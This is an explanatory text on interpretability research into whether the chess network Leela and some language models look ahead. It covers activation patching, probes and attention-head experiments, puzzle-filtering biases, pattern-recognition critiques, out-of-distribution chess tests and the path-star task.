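Jenner and colleagues didn't use the ratings, partly to avoid quirks of human play and partly because a weaker network more directly measures what networks find difficult. A weaker network still doesn't measure decision depth, because that requires a stated heuristic and a search at each depth.

Even then, the ranking can change as the search goes deeper. In a sample Stockfish evaluation that Lichess publishes, a pawn advance leads a bishop move by 0.04 of a pawn at depth 31, but the bishop move ranks first at depths 34 and 36. Puzzles are easier to measure because the right move is so much better than the others that a small change in the evaluations is unlikely to change the ranking.

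## Leela on puzzles that a weaker network fails

To find positions in which Leela probably has to look ahead, Jenner and colleagues used a much smaller chess network as a stand-in for play by heuristics. When the small network misses a move that Leela finds, Leela must be computing something that the small network doesn't, and this may be lookahead. The researchers used the small network to select puzzles and then to select the altered boards for activation patching, and both choices affect how much the results prove.

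### How Leela chooses a move

Leela is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and Leela treats each square as one token. It has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each of its 15 layers updates 768 activations per square. For each square, the input gives the piece on it, labelled as the player's or the opponent's instead of white or black. The input also marks which squares some type of piece could reach from that square in one move, so Leela doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch.

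Attention heads move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information the first square receives from the second. One head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and Leela's 360 heads (24 per layer) together have the 1.5 million mentioned earlier. Unlike parameters, these weights are different for every position.

After the last layer, Leela scores each move from the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. It then turns the scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the earlier layers store future moves in a similar way, on the squares where those moves start or land. This gave them specific squares to test.

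Leela was trained on games in which an earlier network chose moves with the engine's external search, so it had to predict in a single pass what a search had found. Looking ahead would help with this, but a network that learns enough patterns can predict the result of a search without searching. Leela's strong play doesn't show that it looks ahead either. A bot that uses only a policy network, slightly smaller than Leela's, is rated above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

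The researchers made one change to the network. They trained Leela further until it behaved the same with or without the previous positions of the game, and then left those positions out of its input. Otherwise, they would have had to alter the history to match each altered board. The new version was as strong as the original. Some attention heads that they had already studied still seemed to serve the same function, though they checked this only informally.

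### Selecting the puzzles

The small network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela. The filter works as follows:

1. Start with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.
2. Discard a puzzle if the small network gives any of the player's moves a probability above 10%.
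3. Discard it if Leela gives any of the player's moves a probability below 50%.
4. Discard it if the small network gives the opponent's first reply a probability below 50%.

This leaves 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original number. Most of the others were too easy, because the small network could solve them.

Step 2 applies to every move the player makes. For the third move, the small network receives the board after the first two, so a puzzle qualifies only if the network misses the follow-up even after the sacrifice has been played. Because of step 3, the researchers know which future move to look for. If Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines. Step 4 keeps the third move predictable. If the opponent had two good replies, the right third move would depend on which one they chose, and no probe could reliably read it from the starting position.

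Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and didn't adjust them to improve their results. But the results did influence their decision to filter with a weaker network. In a post about the project, they explain that early experiments on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as they removed the puzzles the weaker network could solve. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism, but it means the average effects come from positions where the mechanism is unusually easy to see.

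### Selecting the altered boards

Activation patching compares a position with an altered copy, so the result depends on the alteration. When the researchers took activations from another puzzle chosen at random, many parts of Leela seemed important because the two boards differed in almost every way. They needed a small change that spoils the right move for a reason that is hard to see.

For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if it met three conditions:

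- Leela's probability for the originally right move falls below 10%.
- The small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. If the small network gave the move 10% before, for example, it must still give it at least 8.3%.
- The difference between Leela's estimated chances of winning and losing rises by no more than 0.1. Larger rises usually meant that the change had made some other move extremely good, for instance by leaving the opponent's queen where the player could take it.

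From the remaining candidates, the program picked the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the altered square is h6. A piece there would block the rook's check from h4, so the sacrifice would no longer lead to mate. This alteration changes Leela's preference but hardly affects the small network's.

The effects found by patching therefore come from computations that the small network lacks or barely uses. But the choice of puzzles does not determine where in Leela those effects appear.

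### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations of one square at one layer at a time. In the g6 puzzle, the most important square in the early layers was h6, where the boards differ. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook lands on the third move, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands on the first.

The averages over all puzzles show the same sequence. The altered square matters at the input because it is the only difference between the boards, and the first move's target square matters at the output because Leela calculates that move's score partly from it. The network's design gives no such reason for the third move's target square to matter, but replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, as reported earlier.

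The comparison figure of 0.55 is a demanding control because it averages the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. If the third move's square were just one of many squares with some tactical importance, this figure should have been higher.

Replacing all 64 squares at once would give Leela's output for the altered board, where the right move has a probability below 10%. Since Leela starts at 50% or more, the full reduction is at least 2.2. Replacing a single square at a single layer, which gives a reduction of 1.88, can therefore account for a large part of the full effect, but not all of it.

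The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The researchers also repeated the experiments with Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of its move probabilities. The results were similar, as expected, because both outputs come from the same 15 layers.

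The effect varies widely between puzzles. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Jenner told Filan (2024) that some of the filtered puzzles show no effect at all. He thought this was reasonable in many of the ones he looked at, but added that his judgment perhaps shouldn't convince readers. When there is an effect, he said, it is often big, with the probability of the right move falling from 50% or 60% to around 10%.

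### The attention head L12H12

If Leela uses what it stores on the third move's square, that information has to reach the first move's square. To find out how, Jenner and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time. Replacing the output of L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than replacing that of any other head. Its position fits the patching results, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

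In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The ablation described earlier set only this weight to zero, which reduced the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. As a control, the researchers set the other 4,095 weights to zero together, which had a much smaller effect.

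Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The control makes it unlikely that zeroing the weight merely does general damage to the network. Still, the effect of removing this connection passes the threshold in just over a tenth of puzzles. In the other puzzles, Leela may use other heads or may not depend on the third move at all, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases.

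### Heads that follow the moves of one piece

Other heads seem to work in the opposite direction, from the third move to its consequences. The researchers inspected attention weights in randomly chosen positions and identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. Together these make up more than a fifth of the network's heads and are spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers.

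Suppose the third move puts a rook on h4. To evaluate that move, Leela would have to compute what the rook attacks from there, and the rook heads could provide this information. Jenner and colleagues tested the idea by zeroing the weights that carry information out of the third move's square, only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They kept the connection to the square the piece moves from so that Leela could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles that continue after the third move, where there is more to compute.

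In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. The same intervention in heads for other pieces, or on a randomly chosen square, had little effect. The effect therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece, as expected if Leela computes what the moved piece could do next.

This effect is far more common than the one in L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger, removing between about 1,400 and 1,800 weights, depending on the piece, instead of one. The heads also have simpler uses, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. A rook head can transmit the information that h4 is on the same file as the enemy king, which is true before anyone moves. Removing that information would hurt a network whether it looked ahead or relied on a learned pattern.

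### A probe for the third move

The patching results show that the third move's square matters, but not that its activations identify the third move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a probe modelled on L12H12, which picks out the third move's square by comparing it with the first move's square. Let $x_i$ be the 768 activations of square $i$ after a given layer, $t_1$ the square where the first move lands and $t_3$ the square where the third move lands. The probe's probability that $t_3$ is square $y$ is

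$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(x_y^\top U^\top V x_{t_1} + c\right).$$

$U$ and $V$ are learned $32 \times 768$ matrices. $V$ reduces the activations of the first move's square to 32 numbers, and $U$ does the same for square $y$. The probe takes the dot product of these two lists to score $y$. The constant $c$ is the same for every square, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

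The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if there were only three squares, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the powers would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

A second probe has the same form but its own matrices. It takes the landing square and predicts the square the piece comes from, which completes the move. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the landing square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

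The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters. But this control doesn't show how much of the remaining 77 points comes from stored future moves. A trained network with no lookahead would still represent useful facts, such as which squares each piece attacks and where the king can escape, and a probe could use these to guess the next move in a forced line. A trained network known not to look ahead would be a better comparison, but none is available.

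In Filan's interview, Jenner called the probe result "very suggestive" but said he would be worried about claims that rested on it alone. He also said that subtracting the direction the probe had found from Leela's activations often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes to the activations. The researchers had no result in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different move, whereas Bush and colleagues could make their Sokoban agent take a new route. The evidence that Leela uses the third move comes from patching and ablation, which don't use the probe.

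Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later obtained similar results with the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied the filter again and got 23,601 puzzles, on which their probe reached 90%. This makes a simple error in the original analysis less likely, but it doesn't show that the finding holds for other networks.

### The filter favours sacrifices

The filter was meant to keep hard puzzles, but it also changed the mix of puzzles in the set. It raised the share in which the opponent's reply lands on the square of the player's first move from 47% to 83%. The table gives the approximate number of puzzles for each percentage.

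| First two moves land on | Before the filter | After the filter | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same square | 423,000 | 18,700 | 4.4% |
| Different squares | 477,000 | 3,800 | 0.8% |

The filter, which kept puzzles that the small network failed, was more than five times as likely to keep a puzzle if the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. The small network probably finds sacrifices hard because they lose material at once, so the filter probably keeps more positions where choosing a move greedily by material count is wrong. Not every puzzle it keeps has to be such a position, because both moves also land on the same square in an even exchange.

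When Jenner and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, nearly all the effects were weaker in puzzles where the moves land on different squares. Most results kept the same pattern, but the head L12H12 was an exception. In these puzzles, removing the single weight from the third move's square to the first move's square had less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. They suggest that the head may have a different function there. They also checked whether it sends the information to the square of the opponent's reply instead, and found an even smaller effect.

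Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divided the puzzles more finely. Among three-move puzzles, L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. In this group, it mattered more if the third move gave checkmate. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move and the third move doesn't return to the first square, replacing the output of any single head had little effect.

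The evidence is strongest for puzzles in which the player offers a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player has a strong follow-up. In these puzzles, Leela often depends on information about the follow-up and passes some of it through one known head. For other kinds of puzzles, the evidence supports the same conclusion less strongly, and how the information travels through the network is less clear.

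### How much the small network's failure proves

A heuristic may still solve a puzzle that a network with 390,000 parameters fails. A network 280 times larger can store many more patterns, including ones that depend on several conditions. For example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 works when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, unless something can block the check.

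In the g6 puzzle, which the paper presents as an example of those it used, the rook gives checkmate in one move after the sacrifice and the capture. Any player who recognises checkmate can find that move at depth 1. But a puzzle passes the filter only if the small network gives each of the player's moves, including the mating move, a probability of at most 10%. So the small network misses at least some moves that need no lookahead, and the filter can't separate lookahead from the ordinary chess knowledge that the small network lacks.

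Using a larger network as the filter would remove more of the puzzles that can be solved without lookahead, but that network might look ahead too, and the filter would then also discard puzzles that require lookahead. A greedy player with a stated heuristic avoids this problem because it can't look ahead, however good its heuristic is. The heuristic could include material, king safety and immediate checkmates. The puzzles that this player fails and Leela solves would be disagreement positions in the strict sense. Researchers could then test whether the effect of the third move's square stays as large on these puzzles.

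The filter's weakness matters less for the experiments inside Leela than it would for a test of its move choices. Jenner and colleagues didn't select puzzles or altered boards according to what Leela stores on the third move's square, so the selection doesn't explain why the effects are concentrated there. But the filter leaves open whether Leela gets that information by working through the moves or by recognising a pattern that involves the same square.

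Keeping only solved puzzles also limits the conclusion. It makes the third move identifiable, but it leaves no failures to compare with the successes. The experiments can show that Leela depends on information about the third move when it succeeds, but not that this information separates success from failure. Sandmann and colleagues later found the same mechanisms in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, so their presence doesn't guarantee the right move.

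### The limits that Jenner and colleagues state

The first of the four main limitations the paper lists is that it doesn't describe precisely how Leela looks ahead. It identifies squares and heads that matter, but not how Leela arrives at a third move or evaluates it. In the interview, Jenner said Leela might start with an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and look for a first move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and judge each by what could follow. The experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

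The second limitation is that the experiments follow one line of play, so they don't test for search. Jenner's post gives an example of lookahead without search. A network could examine one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a move that a heuristic rates as safe.

The third is that the positions are unusual. According to the post, the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, though the researchers observed this only informally. The post also says that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. Jenner told Filan his best guess was that some lookahead always takes place, but that heuristics often determine the move without it. If so, removing the lookahead in those positions would not change the move, so patching would not detect it.

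Chess may favour lookahead more than other tasks do, because its rules are exact, its states are clearly defined, and a single future move can decide the game. The paper also warns that its error margins cover only statistical error, which is small with so many puzzles. It adds that unknown systematic errors could be much larger.

Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" in the first version of the paper and "clear evidence" in the final one. The earlier phrase conveys the scope better, because they claim that lookahead occurs in some positions, not that it explains how Leela usually plays. But "proof" is too strong, because a learned pattern could still produce similar effects.

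## Longer lines, rival lines and the pattern-recognition objection

Leela's training games must contain many sacrifices. A network that has learned what successful sacrifices look like could play them without looking ahead. It would beat a greedy player who counts material, but only because it has a better heuristic.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network on positions from 10 million Lichess games to predict Stockfish's ratings. Their program chooses a move by comparing the network's ratings of the positions one move ahead, which is a greedy choice with a learned heuristic under the definitions used here. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that the program was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against engines. The network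 might still look ahead internally when it rates a position, so the result shows only that a player can be very strong without any lookahead outside the network.

### Patterns that cover several moves

One critic of Jenner and colleagues' paper developed the objection in detail and tested it on Leela. The critic starts with what they call multi-move patterns, which include conditions on where pieces will be able to go later. In the knight sacrifice on g6, for example, the rook must be able to reach h4, and h6 must be empty. A network that checks these conditions has to use information about h4 when it rates the move to g6 and has to change its choice when a piece appears on h6. Jenner and colleagues found both effects, but they would also find them in a network that had only learned the pattern.

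The critic then argues that lookahead should generalise better than pattern recognition, because a procedure that works out the consequences of moves can handle any position with the same rules. A network that relies on patterns must see enough versions of each one to learn exactly which conditions matter, so it needs much more data and should fail more often in unusual positions.

The last step uses Leela's second output, its estimate of the chances of winning, drawing and losing. If Leela chooses a move because it has found a forced mate, its estimated chance of winning should also be close to 100%. If it has only recognised a promising pattern, that chance can be moderate or even low.

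### Leela on composed problems

To test this, the critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association of problem composers. Composed problems look different from ordinary games, and composers try to make the first move hard to guess. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic had 54,424 left. In many of these, White is winning easily and only has to find the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of those, White mates in fewer than ten moves.

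Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. It did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, while the critic expected the opposite from a player who calculates. Its average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. The estimate also followed the material count. When White was far enough behind in material, it averaged about zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

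The result for longer mates is the weakest part of this evidence. The critic attributes it to composers putting more effort into a surprising first move in short problems, which confounds length with surprise. Mates from ordinary games show the opposite trend. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, a larger Leela network, on Lichess mates without external search, and Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network. Chess players count only the winner's moves, but here both players' moves count, so a mate in five takes nine moves.

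| Mate in | Solved, Lin and colleagues | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Miłosz and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every move by the winning side keeps the mate, so longer puzzles offer more chances to fail. The last column corrects for this by dividing each of their figures by the one above it, which assumes that a mate in five becomes as hard as an average mate in four once the first move is right. Even with this correction, accuracy on the first move falls to about 75%. The two papers disagree most about mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues excluded longer mates that Lichess files under the same label, which should have made their set easier. The papers therefore probably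 differ in how they score the puzzles too.

Worse performance on longer lines isn't evidence for lookahead either, because a pattern recogniser should also do worse on them. Longer patterns have more conditions and appear less often in training.

The winning estimates are stronger evidence. Suppose Leela gives a 100% chance of winning whenever it has found the mate, and otherwise gives the 30% it gives in unsolved problems. An average of 40% would then mean that it had found the mate in only about one solved problem in seven. But Leela's preferred move and its winning estimate don't always agree. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined, a rook sacrifice wins the queen. They read a ranking of moves from each of Leela's layers, and the sacrifice came first in almost all of them. Leela nevertheless gives the position a 71.8% chance of being lost. After the sacrifice is played, it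 gives a 99.5% chance of winning. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that the network has no information about the winning line, and one in seven may be too low.

### Jenner's replies

Jenner thought instead that most of the composed problems were too hard for Leela, and that it often found the first move by luck because the move looked natural for other reasons. If so, the low winning estimates and the lack of a decline with length are weak evidence about positions where Leela does look ahead. His team had used the small network to remove puzzles that could be solved this way.

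Based on this explanation, Jenner expected that on the composed problems patching would have smaller effects, the small network would give the right first move a fair probability, and Leela would often make mistakes later in the line even after a correct start. The critic had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected readers to object that the test would then use only puzzles that networks are bad at.

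Jenner and the critic agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Jenner thought it quite plausible that lookahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, but he rejected the claim that the test had ruled out a substantial role for it. The critic accepted that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and lookahead sometimes helps.

The remaining disagreement was partly about what to look for. The critic expected that a network that learns to search would need less stored knowledge, and so would start discarding patterns at some point in training, as networks do in some toy tasks. The critic doubted that Leela ever reached that point. Jenner agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but he saw no clear turning point on the scale from a table of memorised answers to an exhaustive search. He claimed only that Leela's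 computation has a particular structure in some positions, which can be true even if Leela relies mostly on patterns.

Newer results fit his view that puzzles are a poor measure of overall strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 further on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on 100,000 Lichess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points on Elo, the standard chess rating scale. It lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network and won 169. The extra training may have improved its lookahead or its knowledge of tactical patterns, but the gain didn't make up for what the network lost in other positions.

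### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Cruz studied the same version of Leela as Jenner and colleagues to see how its behaviour varies between types of puzzle. He gave each puzzle a code with one digit per move, numbering the squares in the order pieces first land on them. The sacrifice on g6 has the code 112, because the knight and the pawn that captures it land on the same square and the rook lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, the three moves end on three different squares.

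The puzzle types are labelled by the squares the three moves land on, with a repeated digit marking a repeated square. Patching the third move's square had the largest effect in type 112, a smaller one in type 123, and the smallest in type 122, where the player's second move lands on the same square as the opponent's reply. In type 111, where all three moves land on one square, two other heads matter more than L12H12, which links the third move's square to the first move's.

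The effects follow a similar order two moves later. In 11223 puzzles, the third, fourth and fifth moves repeat the 112 arrangement, and patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect. The effect is moderate in 11234 puzzles, which end with three different squares, and barely visible in 11233 puzzles, which end in the 122 arrangement. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's in 11223 puzzles. The 12334 puzzles are an exception to the pattern.

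The head L12H17 has a similar function in other positions. It mainly carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. It matters in five-move puzzles but hardly at all in three-move ones, and unlike L12H12, it is more important when the line doesn't end in checkmate.

For the seventh move, Cruz used 2,200 longer puzzles and had to loosen the filter to find that many. A probe could identify the square where the seventh move lands, but with low accuracy, only slightly better than on a network with random parameters. Patching that square had a small effect in most classes. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near Leela's limit. It is unclear why probes can read the opponent's moves quite well when patching their squares has little direct effect.

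These results offer some evidence for both planning and pattern matching. If Leela had memorised each combination as a whole, there would be no obvious reason for the same head to do the same job at moves one to three and again at moves three to five. That reuse suggests a general method for linking a later move to an earlier one. But a player who worked out the moves would not need different machinery depending on which squares coincide or whether the line ends in mate. Cruz calls the reused parts "general pattern-matching mechanisms" and acknowledges that he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

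### Positions with two good lines

Jenner and colleagues followed one line per puzzle, which can't show whether Leela compares lines. Cruz therefore looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. In each line, Leela also had to give at least 70% to the opponent's reply and to the player's next move. Neither line could end in mate, and the squares of the player's four moves, two in each line, had to be different. Only 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles qualified. The patching results he presents for individual classes cover 267 of them.

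He then made an altered board on which both first moves were worse, and copied its activations into the original position one square at a time. Replacing the activations on the destination square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A. Doing this for B's third move often raised them too, and the same happened with the lines reversed. In a separate test, L12H12 linked the third move to the first within each line, with no clear links between the two lines.

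Leela therefore seems to hold information about the later moves of two lines at once. That is more than Jenner and colleagues could show, but the rise in A's probability is less impressive than it sounds. Move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering B's probability raises A's. If both moves have the same score and patching lowers B's score by 1, the softmax function raises A from 50% to 73%, even though A's score hasn't changed.

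The result fits a simple search, in which the network evaluates each line separately and the output layer picks the better one, but it fits equally well with two learned patterns that each support a different first move. A better test would vary how much each line wins, for example a pawn, a knight or a rook, and check whether Leela's preference changes with the difference.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation inside BT4. They approximated its layers with thousands of simpler units called features, many of which respond to something a person can describe, such as an opposing knight. For random positions, they listed the 100 features that most affected each of the network's two top-ranked moves. The lists overlapped by only 7.1% on average, and by 1.6% when the network ranked one move clearly above the other. Randomly chosen features would be expected to overlap by 0.17%. BT4 therefore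 evaluates rival moves largely in parallel, but the features that most affect a move may describe the current position rather than the line that follows.

### The same tactics on unfamiliar boards

Telling lookahead from pattern recognition requires positions where they predict different moves. One way to find them is to move a familiar tactic to an unfamiliar part of the board. Without pawns or castling, a chess position can be rotated or mirrored without changing its result, so a sacrifice that forces mate on the right edge also forces mate at the top after a quarter turn. Lookahead from the rules should work equally well in both positions, while a pattern learned on one edge may not transfer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed this kind of comparison for chess programs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested six language models on pairs of positions related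 by a half-turn, and none of them rated the two positions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network on boards unlike any in its training. They used the same network design as Ruoss and colleagues and trained it on about 525 million positions to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training set every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a player's two bishops stand on squares of the same colour. Pawn promotion can produce such positions in real games, so the researchers could test the network on real examples it had never seen. They also tested it on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960 and on artificial boards with up to 15 white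 knights.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Whole puzzle line correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | |
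| Two to four rooks and many knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | |

The puzzle results seem to favor the network, since a drop of 2.8 points on the first move could easily be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each group. But an extra queen elsewhere on the board may not affect the tactic, so the network could often use a pattern it had already learned. The unfamiliar puzzles were also slightly shorter on average.

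The network's skill transfers much less well to other positions. The figure for Chess960 starts is hard to interpret because many opening moves are about equally good, and the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time. On the boards full of knights, it made legal moves nine times out of ten but found one of the top ten moves only 14% of the time, so knowing how the pieces move was not enough for it to find good moves.

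The network also did worse at Chess960 in full games against Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments against five weakened versions of the engine, starting the Chess960 games after ten moves by each side. The network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. Against players on Lichess, however, its ratings were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so they too lose some skill in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

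The drop against Stockfish is evidence that the network depends on familiar positions, but it doesn't rule out lookahead. A player who looks ahead still needs a heuristic to rate the positions at the end of each line, and a learned heuristic may also be unreliable on unfamiliar boards. Short forced mates avoid this problem because the line ends in checkmate and needs no rating. Cruz composed a few positions in which two different first moves each force mate in two. Lichess puzzles contain no such positions, and Leela may never have been trained on one. Even in some simple positions, Leela chose neither mate. In one of them, L12H12 still linked the right squares, but only weakly. When Cruz changed the position to make Leela's preferred rook moves less attractive, Leela chose the mates and the links became much stronger. These positions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern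 account predicts this kind of failure.

### Changing one detail

Another test uses pairs of positions that are almost identical but differ in a detail that makes the sacrifice work in one and fail in the other. If that detail seldom mattered in training, a network that works out the line should still change its move, while one that relies on a pattern should miss the difference.

Jenner and colleagues' altered boards can't be used to measure how often Leela makes the right adjustment, though they look like such pairs. The program that selected them kept only alterations that sharply lowered Leela's probability for the original move, so it discarded every case in which Leela failed to respond to the change. A fair test would use Stockfish to choose alterations that refute a sacrifice, then count how often Leela stops playing it.

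Changing a detail that shouldn't matter is just as informative. In a position that Lin and colleagues analyse, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly prefers a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the probability to 91.7%. Switching off a feature that detects that pawn has almost the same effect.

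Lin and colleagues trace part of this to the queen's safety. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and without it there is more reason to move the queen. Protecting a piece is a sensible heuristic, but it's irrelevant when the next move ends the game. A one-move lookahead that recognised checkmate would find the right answer with or without the pawn. The example shows that a heuristic can outweigh a winning move, but such misses are rare. Miłosz and colleagues found that BT4 fails only about 12 of 20,000 mates in one.

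### Changing the rules

Changing the rules tests memorised patterns even harder. In the variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in a Horde tournament without any further training. It made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last, scoring 15% against five weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants. It won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

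The poor result by itself is weak evidence about lookahead, because the network had no information that Black's goal was different, and accurate lookahead towards the wrong goal would also lose. To get round this, the critic of the Leela paper suggested briefly training the network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. If Leela has a general procedure for following moves, it should adapt quickly, because only the opponent's aim has changed. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly because its knowledge of patterns would carry over. Faster learning alone would therefore not settle the dispute. Researchers would also need a comparison network with similar chess knowledge and no lookahead, a control that the probe experiments also lack.

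## Language models on problems where the first step decides

Chess positions have so much in common with past games that a network may recognise the right move without working out what follows. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task, a problem for language models where this kind of recognition can't help. The model has to write a route from a start node to a goal node, and only the first step is a real choice. It writes the route one token at a time and runs its network once for each token, which is called a forward pass.

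### Five arms and one choice

In the example below, five arms leave node 7, and each has four more nodes.

```
7 → 12 → 40 →  3 → 88
7 → 31 → 65 → 22 →  9
7 → 54 → 18 → 97 → 26
7 → 80 →  5 → 71 → 43
7 → 66 → 39 → 14 → 50
```

The model receives the 20 arrows in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, say 43. The right answer is 7, 80, 5, 71, 43. Only the first step requires a choice, because no later node has more than one arrow leaving it.

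Suppose a heuristic rates the goal 1 and every other node 0. All five first steps are then rated 0, so a one-step lookahead rule chooses among them at random and succeeds 20% of the time. The five options remain tied at depths 2 and 3. At depth 4, only the path through 80 reaches the goal, 43, so the decision depth is 4.

This is a limiting case of a disagreement position. In a Sokoban trap or a chess sacrifice, the local rule ranks a losing move highest, but here it gives no guidance. A model that scores 20% is guessing among the arms, not systematically choosing a wrong one.

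The numbers are different in every graph, so a model that reliably beats 20% must be using arrows further along. But it doesn't have to compare the arms. Only one arrow leads into 43, from 71, and following the arrows back from there gives 5 and then 80. Success therefore shows lookahead, because the later steps determine the first, but it doesn't show search.

### Why ordinary training misses the first step

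Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs, including the older language model GPT-2 large and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The networks learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, or 20% for graphs with five arms.

The explanation lies in how language models learn. Training adjusts the network to predict each token of the right answer from the prompt $p$ and the right tokens before it. For a path $r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4$ after the start, it minimises

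$$-\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

In the example, this leads to failure in four stages:

1. To predict 5, the network receives the graph and the right path so far, 7 and 80, even if it would have chosen another arm itself.
2. It can find the one arrow that starts at 80 and copy the number at the other end. The same rule gives 71 and 43, so the network soon predicts the last three nodes correctly without looking ahead.
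3. Only the first node still contributes to the sum. A network that guesses among five arms has an error of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ there.
4. To reduce that error on new graphs, the network has to follow three arrows back from the goal. Following only two gives 5, which is as wrong as any other answer, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

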